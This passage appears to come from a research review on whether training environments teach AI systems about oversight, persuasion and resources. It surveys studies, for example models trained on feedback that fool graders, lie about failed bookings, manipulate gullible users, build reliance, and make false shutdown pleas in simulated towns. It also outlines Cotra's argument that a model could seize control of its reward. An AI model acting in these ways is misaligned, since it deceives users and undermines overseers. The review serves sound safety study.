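This is strong evidence that training can make a model better at getting past human judges, but weaker evidence that the model learned anything about them. The programming model's environment contained no people. Its reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, a rule the researchers chose because their evaluators tended to write a few simple tests. The model could learn to pass simple tests without learning that anyone would run them, just as the can-collecting robot learned to recharge without learning about its rescuer. Wen and colleagues also tried a detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it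 did little better than chance on their own model. This would be consistent with the model having picked up a convincing style without keeping track of which answers were wrong, though the test doesn't establish that.

The study covers two tasks and evaluators of one skill level, working under time pressure. Later work is consistent with its findings. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on human feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect rating by 48 percent, to more than 80 percent. In a simulated marketplace, the training also increased all four kinds of misleading language measured, including unverified claims and statements that are true but deceptive. Çağatan and Zhao cite the flattery of OpenAI's chat models in 2025 as an example from a widely used product.

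### Learning whom to mislead

Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models, and gave it a clue about the user judging it. The users talked about a personal problem or asked for a booking, advice on a risky choice or a discussion of politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. The model encouraged habits that users knew were bad for them and claimed that failed bookings had succeeded.

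All the simulated users in these first runs rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic, so the researchers reran the personal-problem conversations with only 2 percent of users open to manipulation. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and manipulate them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Some descriptions implied that the user was gullible, but the model still learned whom to manipulate when the researchers removed that hint and left only other differences.

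A calculation shows why rarity gave so little protection. If honest advice earns +1 from ordinary users and −1 from susceptible ones, flattery earns the reverse, and 2 percent of users are susceptible, then constant honesty averages 0.96 and constant flattery −0.96, while a model that tells the two groups apart earns 1. The gain over constant honesty is only 0.04 per conversation on average, but it comes entirely from conversations with susceptible users, where flattery earns 2 points more. Training therefore favors honesty with ordinary users and flattery with susceptible ones, and the model can learn to do both by using the description to tell them apart.

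Mixing safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in several settings. In the booking conversations, however, the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking at all, a tactic the second model was less likely to catch. Cotra had predicted that adding a better judge would cause this kind of shift.

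The same study shows why a model's account of its own motives is unreliable here. When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful replies by citing the user's wellbeing.

A model can also become more persuasive without telling people apart. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two open models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts from real product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles. An audience of 20 simulated customers, voters or readers, each with a written personality, compared two messages, and the model trained on the one the majority preferred. One version also trained the model to predict what each audience member thought of the messages, which is a direct way to teach persuasion.

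The trained models usually won slightly more often than the originals. In sales, the Llama model trained to predict the audience's thoughts won about 55.9 percent of the time against the original. Real people preferred its pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent), so this skill carried over from simulated customers to human ones. Predicting the audience's thoughts helped only a little. Models trained that way won 50.2 to 51.6 percent of contests against those trained on the choices alone, averaged over the two models.

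El and Zou's main result is that deception rose along with success. The largest increase, 188.6 percent, was in disinformation in one model's social media posts, which rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of posts. But deception and success did not always rise together. The Llama model's posts won more readers after training, although the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8 percent to between 5.5 and 6.6 percent. The Qwen model's sales pitches became more misleading (from 0.9 to 1.4 percent with the simpler method) but won almost exactly half of their contests, so the model gained nothing from the deception.

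Every message in these experiments went to the whole audience, so the models had no incentive to learn which people were easy to mislead. Williams and colleagues' chatbot talked to one user at a time and had information about who that user was, and it learned to identify the users who were easy to mislead.

### Building reliance over time

These experiments rewarded models for single messages or very short conversations. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became too unstable to produce more harm than it did with one or two steps. In a longer relationship, an advisor could change how readily the person follows its advice in general.

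Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models this with a number ε, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advisor. It changes from one round to the next:

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(1 − εₜ)

Here η is how much the advisor's message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. The advisor earns approval each round. A plain, helpful answer builds no reliance (η = 0). A message that builds reliance is slightly less useful and lowers the advisor's approval by c in that round. But people who rely on an advisor question it less, so each unit of reliance ε adds α to its approval in every round.

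In Oberman's example, α is 1, c is 0.1, η is 0.01, reliance doesn't fade and γ is 0.95. A dependence-building message in the first round lowers approval by 0.1 and then raises it by 0.01 in each later round. In a session of 15 rounds, the 14 later gains add up to about 0.097 after discounting, so the message lowers total approval. A sixteenth round brings the gains to 0.102, so the message raises total approval. The best possible advisor therefore gives plain answers in sessions of 15 rounds and starts to build dependence in sessions of 16.

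If the relationship never ended, the same advisor would build dependence for its first 64 rounds, until the person followed its advice about 47 percent of the time. If that dependence faded by 5 percent per round, building it would never be worthwhile.

Oberman uses the model to compare safeguards. Measuring an advisor's influence once, before release, gives no protection, because the advisor's own messages change that influence afterwards. A cap that holds throughout the relationship limits how much control the person can lose. Resetting reliance often enough removes the advisor's incentive to build it. Neither safeguard reverses the effects of advice the person has already followed. In the model, a reset returns reliance to its starting level, but wiping a real chatbot's memory may not change a customer's habits.

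Oberman proved a result about the best possible advisor but did not train one. The proof assumes that reliance raises approval, and it leaves out people who use advice to form their own plans. Oberman cites 2026 analyses of real conversations that found measurable deference to AI systems. These analyses support the assumption that people defer, but they don't show that any system has learned to cultivate deference.

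### Pleasing a grader or holding power

A sceptic could object that these models learned to please a grader, which is very different from learning to hold power. The objection is largely right about what the models learned.

Of the five lessons about people, persuasion has the best evidence. Williams and colleagues' chatbot changed what it said to suit the person it was talking to. In the conversations about risky choices, it influenced what users went on to do because that led to better ratings later. Even here, training may have made the model inclined to persuade people more than it taught the model how. The harmful behaviour appeared so quickly that the model probably already knew how to flatter people and had learned in training that flattery was rewarded.

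The models learned part of how oversight works. The agents on the grid took the short path only when it was safe, and the booking assistant shifted to behaviour that its second judge tended to miss. But none of them had to predict how long a review would take or what would happen after a bad verdict.

The model could not learn about operators or shutdown from these experiments. A simulated user could mark a reply down but had no operator's authority, and the conversation ended after a message or two whatever the model said.

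Cotra's reply to the sceptic is about what happens after a capable model leaves the laboratory. While people can check its work, pleasing them is the best way to earn reward. Once they can no longer follow what it is doing, a model that wants reward could get more by taking control of how people give it, and a model with other goals would be freer to pursue them. She also considers more direct routes during training, such as bribing an employee to change the scores, but regards them as more speculative. None of these experiments gave a model the choice to take control, so they don't test this step of her argument. Whether gaming one kind of reward leads to other misconduct is a separate question.

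The environments also gave the trained systems no way to learn about resources. A good rating affected a system's weights, but the system couldn't save it for a later conversation or exchange it for anything. In Oberman's model, by contrast, reliance accumulates, and Oberman compares building it to acquiring resources.

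## Scarce resources in a world that does not reset

Owning something does not by itself give an agent influence over others. If a learner puts a toll gate across a mountain pass and charges travellers 0.3 points, for example, the rules of the world determine whether it gains any influence.

Travellers must need the pass. If a detour loses them only 0.2 points, nobody will pay a toll of 0.3. The learner must also be able to keep out travellers who don't pay, which it couldn't do with a gate in an open field. Somebody has to enforce the learner's ownership of the gate, because if travellers can break the lock without consequences, the learner has to hire a guard, and a guard who charges 0.3 per round takes everything the gate earns. The gate also has to last, because travellers who expect it to vanish tomorrow can wait a day. If all of this holds, the learner can ask for things other than points,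 such as a vote or news from the other side.

Resources differ in how easily an owner can withhold them. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson, Hughes and colleagues, 2022) uses the political economist Elinor Ostrom's classification of resources by whether people can keep others from using them and whether one person's use leaves less for the rest. Influence over others depends mainly on being able to keep them from using a resource. A cable company can cut off a household even though watching a channel doesn't use it up. A villager who drinks from a shared river leaves slightly less water but has no say in who else drinks.

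### How long the gate must stand

Suppose the gate takes 1 point to build and brings in 0.3 points per round. After n rounds, the learner's net gain is 0.3n − 1. If the world resets after three rounds, the learner has lost 0.1, so training makes building less probable. If the world lasts four rounds, the learner gains 0.2, and if it lasts ten, the learner gains 2. More practice in the three-round world would only teach the learner more firmly not to build.

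Discounting delays the break-even point. If the first toll arrives one round after building and γ is 0.9, four tolls are worth 0.93 and five are worth 1.11, so the builder comes out ahead from the fifth round. If γ is below about 0.77, the builder never breaks even, even in a world that lasts forever.

A lasting world is also not enough if training scores each task separately. Suppose gates survive from one three-round task to the next. The learner that builds one ends its task with −0.1, and the learner in each later task collects 0.9 whatever it does. That income doesn't favor any action, so training still discourages building. Developers who instead compared whole models over ten such tasks would keep a model that built one gate at the start, because it would score 8 points more than one that built none.

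### What can last

Property is the simplest thing that can persist, and an agent can learn from it that controlling resources brings influence. If the world resets, the agent has no reason to invest and never spends a long time depending on someone else for access to a resource.

Debt can teach a learner to care about what happens to other agents. A learner that has lent 5 points loses them if someone switches off the borrower, so it has a reason to predict other agents' shutdowns as well as its own. A lender can also put pressure on a borrower who can't repay. A reset cancels every debt, and if lenders know when it is coming, they have no reason to make loans that fall due after it.

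Reputation can teach a learner about oversight and persuasion. In the earlier example, the repairer averaged 8 points for careless work with a reassuring note and 7 for careful work, because the inspector opened only one machine in five. Suppose the inspector now remembers, and never sends another machine to a repairer she has caught. Careless work still gains 1 point on the current machine, but it carries a one-in-five chance of losing all future work. If even one more machine is coming, that future work is worth at least 8 points, so the expected loss is at least 1.6 points, which is more than the gain. The repairer therefore does best to work carefully on every machine except the last one before the reset.

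Learning agents may not respond to reputations, even lasting ones. Johanson and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by McKee and others in which players had to share the work of keeping a water supply clean. Human groups cooperated only when they could easily track who had contributed. Self-interested learning agents failed to cooperate whether or not they could identify one another.

A learner can learn who its operators are from the offices in its environment. If one character always gives the orders, the learner may learn to obey that character. If the office passes to someone else, the learner has to learn that authority belongs to whoever holds the office now, and that the next holder may reverse a decision. It can't learn this in an environment that resets before the first handover.

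Rules made by vote can teach an agent that authority rests on rules and that people can be persuaded to change them. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes such a system for AI agents with different owners. The agents vote on rules, which become programs on a public blockchain, and ordinary software carries them out. Humans write the founding rules, including the minimum stakes and the reputation formula, and no agent can alter them. An agent in this system could learn which rules a majority can change. If every episode started from the original rules, no vote would have lasting consequences, and the agent would have little reason to win one.

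### Learning to trade from nothing

Johanson and colleagues tested whether agents that start with no knowledge can learn to trade. In Fruit Market, ten players gather apples and bananas for 1,000 steps. Apple farmers pick apples immediately but have only a 5 percent chance per step of picking bananas. They earn 1 point for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana. Banana farmers have the opposite skills and rewards. Even at the worst rate on offer, three apples for one banana, an apple farmer who trades gets 8 points instead of 3.

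The agents still needed a lot of help to discover trade. When they could exchange fruit only by dropping it or handing it to a neighbour, they soon stopped doing either, because an agent that gave fruit away usually got nothing back. Trade appeared when players could post offers, such as two apples for one banana, and the environment swapped the fruit whenever two nearby players made compatible offers. The program therefore enforced ownership, and no player could cheat or steal. Johanson and colleagues point out that human societies do this through conventions and institutions, and that their experiment leaves open how those arise.

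Trade also depended on hunger. Players lost a point per step if they hadn't eaten for 30 steps. They soon learned to avoid nearly all of this penalty, but when the researchers removed it, trade never developed. Instead, players mostly gathered the fruit they liked best, however slowly, and ate it at once, so they rarely had anything to exchange. Trade returned, without the penalty, when the researchers made players depend on one another by preventing them from gathering their favourite fruit themselves.

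Prices followed scarcity. With equal numbers of apple and banana trees, the agents settled on trading three apples for three bananas. With twice as many apple trees, they settled on three apples for two bananas. On a map with an apple-rich region, a banana-rich region and walls, prices differed from place to place. Some agents in the neutral middle became merchants, buying fruit where it was cheap and selling it where it was expensive, but only when the researchers cut the number of trees in the middle to a quarter or less. At a quarter, about half of the agents there became merchants, and they earned 22 to 32 percent more than their neighbours. No merchants appeared in the versions without walls, where every agent could walk to either market.

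The clearest lesson about influence came from an action the researchers tried and then dropped, which let an agent accept the best nearby offer. In all 14 settings, one type of farmer learned to make offers and the other to accept them, and the price moved in favour of those making the offers. With equal numbers of trees, banana farmers earned almost 1,500 points per episode and apple farmers just over 1,000, although the rules treated both alike. Accepting was easier to learn, and the agents that settled on it first left the others to set the price.

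A merchant's advantage in Fruit Market lasted at most 1,000 steps. Each episode started on a new map, and players had nothing durable to buy, so no one could build up wealth or a claim on anyone else. The difficulty of discovering trade is also weak evidence about current language models, which have read about markets and would probably try an exchange early on.

### Workers and a tax planner

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), developed at Salesforce, added an authority that also learns. It trained four workers to gather wood and stone, trade them for coins and build houses. They differed in skill, so a house earned its builder between 11 and 22 coins. The authority, a planner, set tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each of ten tax periods, and the revenue went back to the workers in equal shares. Workers earned reward for coins, less the effort of their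 labour. The planner earned reward for a high product of equality and total income.

The workers specialised without being told to. The least skilled gathered materials and sold them, and the most skilled bought materials and built. As in Fruit Market, the environment matched the offers and carried out the trades. One set of weights controlled all the workers. Johanson and colleagues note that this makes trade easier to discover, because what one worker learns is immediately available to the rest.

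High earners also learned to avoid tax by earning a lot in one period and little in the next. This works when the rate falls as income rises. Suppose the tax is 50 percent on the first 100 coins and 10 percent above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 100 in total, while one who earns all 200 in one period pays 60. If the rates were 10 percent and then 50 percent, the first worker would pay 20 and the second would pay 60. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), the later version of the study, found no such avoidance under a schedule modelled on US federal income tax, whose rates rise with income. Avoidance also requires a world that persists across tax periods, because a reset after each period would leave no other period to move income into.

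The workers had to experience many tax rates to learn how to respond to them, which is another example of the variation condition. Zheng and colleagues first trained the workers without taxes and then gradually raised the maximum rate, because heavy taxes at the start might have discouraged them from learning to earn anything. They also had the planner set highly random rates early on.

The planner learned something about indirect influence. A higher tax rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins reduced the incomes of the two least skilled workers, who never earned enough to pay it, because the best builder bought fewer materials from them. With four workers, the planner's taxes scored higher on the planner's own measure than those from a standard formula in tax theory, by 16 percent in the first version and 12 percent in the second. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026)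 cautions that such rankings depend on the chosen measure of welfare and on workers being limited to the actions in the simulation. Workers could not emigrate, hide coins or vote the planner out. They learned to predict and adapt to an authority, but they could influence it only through what they earned.

### An elected leader with work to give out

In *AI Agent Economics* (August 2026), Zhang and Shang put trained language models in a small economy. Their weights were frozen, so the models could adapt only through the information in their context. The main study had 24 worlds, half with GPT models and half with DeepSeek models. Each world had six agents and lasted 25 days.

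Each agent began with 38 units of energy, used 3 per day plus 0.08 for each call to its model, and dropped out when it had none left. At the average rate of calls in the 12 main worlds, an agent that gained no energy would last about eight days. Three hacking puzzles became available each day, and solving them earned 14, 22 and 34 units. Agents could send messages, give one another energy and elect a leader. They had no instructions to trade, lend or campaign.

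In six of the main worlds, the leader decided who got the puzzles. In the other six, agents held the same elections but the system handed out the work at random. Zhang and Shang also ran three sets of four worlds in which the leader allocated work. They removed the instruction to survive in one set, replaced the political vocabulary with neutral symbols in another, and made energy symbolic in the third, so that an agent with none could carry on. They ran a separate world with no paid work.

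| World | Number of worlds | Transfers of energy | Loans | Promises of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader allocates work | 6 | 52 | 13 | 10 |
| Leader has no power | 6 | 34 | 5 | 0 |
| No instruction to survive | 4 | 46 | 1 | 6 |
| Neutral vocabulary | 4 | 47 | 1 | 2 |
| Symbolic energy | 4 | 1 | 0 | 36 |
| No paid work | 1 | 0 | – | – |

Zhang and Shang conclude from the last row that, without production, balances, elections and a way to send energy are not enough to lead agents to make transfers. The agents in that world talked and voted on public supplies but sent one another nothing. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one world, and two of the 12 main worlds also had no transfers despite having paid work. The agents without work also dropped out because they had used up a separate allowance of model calls, while they still had energy, so they may have had no reason to ask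 for more.

Giving the leader real power made the agents more unequal. Zhang and Shang measured inequality as the average of two Gini indices, one for access to work and one for energy, where 0 means that everyone has the same amount. The average was 0.085 higher in worlds where leaders allocated work, mostly because the energy index was 0.149 higher. The index for the number of tasks each agent received was only 0.020 higher. Leaders gave themselves more of the work, but there were fewer days with no work allocated, and the longest spells without work were shorter. Of the 400 ways to relabel the worlds within each model family, 10 would have produced a difference at least as large (p = 0.025), which just met their preset threshold.

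The agents seemed to understand what the office was worth. They made ten promises of work where leaders could keep them and none where leaders couldn't. One candidate promised another agent a task, with first choice of its type, in return for support, then won the election and gave the work to three others. The candidate later admitted, "I made you a promise and I broke it."

Removing the instruction to survive barely affected how often agents rescued others who were about to run out of energy, and neutral vocabulary didn't stop them from competing for office. Making energy symbolic had a much larger effect. Transfers fell from 41 in the matched worlds to 1, but agents still campaigned for control of the work, which now earned them units that did nothing. Promises increased, though some of that increase must come from nobody dropping out, which left more agents to campaign for longer.

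An agent trained from scratch would have no reason to compete for energy that didn't affect its reward. These models competed anyway, so they probably learned to do so in earlier training. The differences between model families also suggest this. GPT worlds accounted for 39 of the 40 transfers that disappeared when energy was symbolic, and DeepSeek worlds accounted for almost all of the promises of work. The study is therefore good evidence of how models that have already learned about elections and debts behave in such an economy, but it can't show what behavior training in that economy would produce. To find that out, researchers would have to update the models on what happened to them, for example by rewarding each agent for the energy it had left.

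### Power over AI agents and power over people

The other parties in the training runs and worlds above were AI agents, so a learner there could learn only about power over AI agents. Some of this might apply to people. Zheng and colleagues tried their learned tax policy on paid human participants recruited online. It balanced equality and productivity about as well as the standard formula, and it did better on a measure that gives more weight to people with lower incomes. This suggests that people and trained agents respond similarly to some incentives, at least in a short game where people's only task is to earn coins.

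People outside such a game have other sources of support. An agent that runs out of energy in Zhang and Shang's worlds depends on the others to survive, but a person who can't afford a toll can often go home, borrow from a sister or complain to a newspaper. People also have authority that doesn't come from wealth. The richest worker in the AI Economist can outbid the others for wood, but a researcher with no coins can stop the simulation and change the rules. In an economy of AI agents, the person with that authority is usually outside the simulation, where the learner can neither observe nor affect them.

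An environment for learning about power over people would have to include that person. Suppose that travellers who resent the toll gate can ask a council to remove it, and that the council does so with probability q after each round. The gate then collects 1/q tolls on average, so it repays its cost only if q is below 0.3. If q depends on how travellers feel about the toll, the learner benefits from finding out what they consider fair, who influences the council, and whether a lower toll or a generous donation would prevent the gate's removal. Players of EVE Online, an online game in which property lasts for years, face other people with long memories, whereas Fruit Market's farmers face a new map every 1,000 steps.

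## How close existing environments come

One proposal for training advanced AI sorts environments into four regimes: a language model learns to answer questions correctly, an agent learns limited tasks such as games, an agent learns general tasks in large, long-running simulations, and an agent competes with other agents. The proposal ranks them in that order from safest to most dangerous, and from hardest to easiest as routes to general intelligence. A question-answering system has never acted in a world and may not pursue goals at all, but many researchers expect it to learn more slowly for that reason. Competing agents set one another ever harder problems, which could speed up learning, but they may also learn to deceive, manipulate or attack, and later treat people the same way.

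The proposal is to take an agent through the regimes in reverse order, from competition to long simulations, then limited tasks, then questions, moving on whenever it has made enough progress. This depends on two guesses. The first is that the safer regimes are hard mainly at the start, so an already intelligent agent could keep improving in them. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing before the age of two and still earned a university degree, perhaps because evolution had prepared her brain to learn from very little. The second guess is that the agent would not keep the dangerous habits it had learned in competition. Developers train language models in roughly the opposite order, first to predict text and later to act for reward.

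The ranking is open to doubt at both ends. A system that can write a good advertising slogan has some model of what people want, even if it has only answered questions. And a competitive world may teach little about power over people if nobody in it has authority over the learner. Checking each environment for specific features is therefore more useful than ranking them: whether another agent can stop or correct the learner, whether anyone judges it, whether anyone can be persuaded, whether resources last, whether reward depends on these things, and whether real people take part. It also matters whether the learner trains there. A model with frozen weights may show what it learned elsewhere, but it learns nothing from reward in that environment.

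### Worlds that train agents from scratch

DeepMind's XLand generates small 3D worlds for two or three players. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues trained agents there on a vast range of games (*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, 2021). Each game rewards players for particular situations, such as standing near a yellow sphere or staying out of an opponent's sight. Players know their own goals but not one another's, and every episode ends after 900 steps, or two minutes. The trained agents earned some reward on every test task that people could solve, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag that the agents had never played.

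XLand contains something like a brief shutdown. Some players carry a gadget that removes another player for three seconds and then returns that player to its starting place. An agent that was earning a point per step loses about 22 points while it is away, plus whatever it would have earned on the way back. It therefore has some reason to avoid being removed and to remove others. Stooke and colleagues saw agents remove players who held an object that mattered to the agent's goal, regardless of what those players intended to do with it. This looks more like a habit of clearing obstacles than a response to what the agent predicted the other player would do. No player has authority over another, and players have no language to bargain in.

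*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind, 2023) describes a second version, which adds rules that the agent may have to discover, such as two objects vanishing when they touch and a third appearing. In training, an agent called AdA gets up to six attempts at each task, lasting 10 to 40 seconds each. The world resets between attempts but AdA's memory doesn't, so it can work out the rules early and use them later. On unfamiliar tasks, it adapted about as fast as trained human players. AdA can remember what it has learned for up to about four minutes, but it loses anything it has gained each time the world resets. It could remember that another player blocked its path in an earlier attempt, but no debt to that player would carry over.

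In Melting Pot, also from DeepMind, researchers train a group of agents in a game for as long as they like, then mix the group with agents it has never met to test how they get on (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*). In one game, apples stop growing back if players strip a patch bare. In a variant, the apples are in rooms that a single player can defend, so a player who leaves some apples to regrow can stop others from taking them. This resembles the toll gate, with the owner acting as the guard.

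Agents that had learned to maximise the whole group's reward often coped worse with strangers than agents that had learned to maximise their own. The group-reward agents may have done worse because they had rarely met anyone who exploited them.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the collection to more than 50 games and 250 tests. It also allowed players to have different roles, which an environment needs if one player is to be the operator and another the learner. In one game, Hidden Agenda, players vote to throw out someone they suspect is a secret saboteur. In another, players claim territory by painting walls, and a player whom others zap twice is out (*Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, 2025). An agent could learn from these games that others can end its participation and that their opinion of it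 matters. But Leibo and colleagues left communication out of the original collection, so players mostly influence one another through visible actions.

Agapiou and colleagues suggest also measuring how the strangers fare, to find out whether a trained group does well by making them worse off. Like the POWER calculations, this could show that an agent is reducing what others can achieve, but not whether it has learned anything about them.

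Neural MMO borrows from online role-playing games, in which many players share a lasting world. In *Neural MMO*, Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019) put up to 128 agents on a map with limited food, gave them 1 point for every step they survived, and let them attack one another. A forest tile stripped of food takes an average of 40 steps to grow back. When the researchers merged populations, agents trained in larger ones always did better. Separate populations also spread out to different parts of the map. In *Neural MMO v1.3* (2020), the world never resets during training, and attackers can take food and water from their targets.

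The world's persistence does little for any one agent. Its reward ends when it dies, and it has no heirs, savings or institutions to leave behind. The 2019 agents also trained with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, so a point earned 500 steps later counted for less than a hundredth of a point.

*Neural MMO 2.0* (Suárez, Isola and colleagues, 2023) has a richer economy than earlier versions, with a global market, professions, weapons and tools, but its world is less permanent because the maps change every round. Entrants in its 2023 competition were scored by the number of tasks their agents completed over many episodes on different maps (*Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Suárez and colleagues report that even the best entries to the previous competition had not learned to use all of the game's systems. They suspect that rewarding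 survival alone favoured a few dominant strategies. Agents may therefore not learn to trade even when the rules include a market, as the farmers of Fruit Market also showed.

### Persuading people at Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy, by contrast, consists largely of talk. Seven players each command a European power before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and no rule requires them to keep promises. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero played 40 games against people in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game.

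Cicero's opponents could ally with it, betray it or eliminate it, and it could change their minds by writing to them. It learned to write messages by imitating those that people had sent in earlier online games, not by being rewarded for persuading people, and it learned to plan its moves largely by playing against copies of itself. Its training was finished before it met the league's players.

Cicero played in an anonymous league, so what it did in one game could not affect how players treated it in the next. A player who betrayed an ally on the last turn faced no later consequences. Cicero did not train in the league. A system that did could learn a lot about persuasion and reputation within a single game, but nothing about the consequences of a reputation that lasts for years.

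### Towns and companies run by finished models

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five copies of a small simulated town for 15 days. Each town started with ten agents and the same set of jobs, rules and resources, and only the language models behind the agents differed. The agents have diaries, records of their relationships and more than 120 tools, some of which work only in certain buildings. Their energy runs down, and they die when it runs out.

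At the town hall, a proposal passes if 70 percent of voters approve. A passed proposal can create an agent, delete one or move resources between agents, and the result is irreversible. When all ten agents vote, seven are enough to delete the others one at a time. If only three agents are left, all three must approve a proposal for it to pass.

| Models in the town | Agents alive at the end | What happened | False pleas about running out of credits |
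|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, no crimes | 18 |
| Ten Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Violence and arson, everyone dead within four days | 4 |
| Ten Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Crimes kept rising to the end | 3 |
| Ten GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few crimes, no votes and little coordination | 0 |
| A mixture of all four | 3 | Crimes rose fast, then levelled off | 7 |

Each figure comes from a single run, but Akkil and colleagues repeated each setup several times and saw the same broad pattern. Since the towns started alike, most of the difference between them must come from the models' earlier training. The models were cheaper than their developers' best ones, so the table is a poor guide to which company's models behave well.

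The most telling behaviour, in the last column, was an agent telling several others that it had no credits, was about to shut down and needed one credit, when the records showed that it still had credits to spend. An agent doing this on purpose must expect that others will pay to prevent a shutdown and that they can't easily check its story. The behaviour combines lessons about shutdown, persuasion and oversight, and was most common in the town with no crimes. That town's government was also less of a check than its survival suggests, since 98 percent of all votes were in favour.

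Offers to buy votes or pay for harm were common but seldom led to a completed deal. The Grok town had about 25 explicit offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes. Checks against the records confirmed no completed bribes and only two vote trades across all five towns, and the recipient refunded one of those trades.

Mixing the models changed how they behaved. Grok agents broke rules against theft, violence and arson in 4.6 percent of their actions when they lived only with one another and in 0.4 percent in the mixed town. The rate for Gemini agents fell from 5.3 to 4.2 percent, while for Claude agents it rose from zero to 0.04 percent. Akkil and colleagues interpret the rise as some influence from worse-behaved agents, but it amounts to three violations in 8,168 actions.

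Like the agents that elected a leader in *AI Agent Economics*, these agents could adapt only through their memories, since nothing updated their weights. To turn the town into a training environment, a developer would have to add a reward, and what the agents learned would depend on that reward. If agents were rewarded for the credits they held on the last day, training would reinforce false pleas as long as other agents believed them. If they were rewarded for the number of agents alive, a false plea that took a credit from an agent in real need could lower the liar's reward.

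Other recent tests have lasting worlds but less politics. *ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places models from several developers in a shared survival game, where they can craft tools, build houses, fit locks to their doors, and trade food and property. Most models could keep a character alive and make equipment, but they did much worse at building, trading and cooperating. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), 12 models each ran a simulated startup for a year, starting with \$200,000. Payroll grows, some clients act in bad faith, and early mistakes get more expensive. Only three models consistently finished with more money than they started with, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best, averaging \$1.27 million. The model is the employer here, so its position is closer to an operator's than to that of a learner someone might dismiss.

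### What Google DeepMind has announced for EVE Online

Unlike the simulated towns, EVE Online has thousands of human players. They have shared one universe since 2003, trading across thousands of star systems and forming alliances that fight and break up. Fenris Creations (2026), which makes the game, announced in May that Google DeepMind would test models in an offline copy of it. Google also bought a minority stake in the studio.

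In August, *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) described the longer-term plan. After the offline copy, the research would move to EVE Frontier, a game with partly programmable rules, to study how people and agents can share a persistent world. DeepMind would consider bringing agents to the live version of EVE Online only once their abilities were mature. The aims include agents that can learn continually without forgetting, remember far more than a model's context can hold, plan over months or years, and negotiate with others.

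These are plans, and neither announcement reports how any agent performed in EVE Online. A Gemini-based helper that answers new players' questions is already in use. EVE Frontier's *Can A Machine Fly The Frontier?* describes a 320-kilometre race between AI pilots, which tests flying rather than dealing with people.

An offline copy of EVE has the game's rules for property and trade but none of its players, who provide much of what could teach a learner about power. DeepMind could fill the copy with AI agents, as Neural MMO does, but what the learner found profitable would then depend heavily on how those agents happened to behave.

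Researchers can also restart a copy whenever they like. If they did so often, building a space station would be as poor an investment as the toll gate was in the three-round world. The plan to study continual learning suggests that agents will change with experience, but the companies have not announced whether experience will update the agents' weights or only add to their memories.

### Offices, customers and automatic graders

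Developers now use rewards to train language models on more ordinary work, such as solving maths problems, writing software and handling customers. They publish little about what these training environments contain, so the public evidence comes mostly from developers who release their models' weights and from tests that researchers build.

DeepSeek's report on its R1 model (2025) describes rewarding the model when a maths answer matches the known answer or a program passes tests. No one in such an environment can stop the model or be flattered by it. The model may still learn to pass the tests with faulty programs, as the model trained by Wen and colleagues did.

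TheAgentCompany, a test that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University released in 2024, simulates a small software firm with its own code store, shared files and chat system. Language models play the staff. The agent's score depends on how much of each task it completes, and some tasks require it to ask colleagues for information, so it has some reason to find out who knows what. But the colleagues can't dismiss it, and the office returns to its original state for the next task, so being helpful or rude to a colleague doesn't affect later tasks.

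Simulated customers can be more or less open to influence, and what an agent learns from them depends much on how the designers calculate the reward. In τ-bench, a 2024 test from the company Sierra, a language model plays a customer of a shop or airline. The agent talks to the customer, follows the company's policy and changes the company's database. It passes only if the database ends up in the one correct state and the customer has received the required information. If a customer wants to swap a pair of shoes for a larger size, an agent that talks them into a refund instead will fail, because the records will be wrong. The chatbots in the experiments of Williams and colleagues also talked to simulated users, but the reward was the user's own rating, and the models learned to manipulate. A developer could switch the simulated shop from the first reward to the second by changing a few lines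 of code.

When a task has no single correct answer, the judge is often another language model. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 (2025) describes a version of the model comparing pairs of answers against a list of criteria during training. Under these criteria, the judge marks down answers that begin by complimenting the user or explain how good they are. Moonshot added such rules to prevent the learner from gaming the judge, which shows that its designers expected an answer's wording could sway the judge. They also acknowledged that the method might favour answers that sound confident. As with the scripted inspector, a learner could exploit such a judge's quirks without learning how people react.

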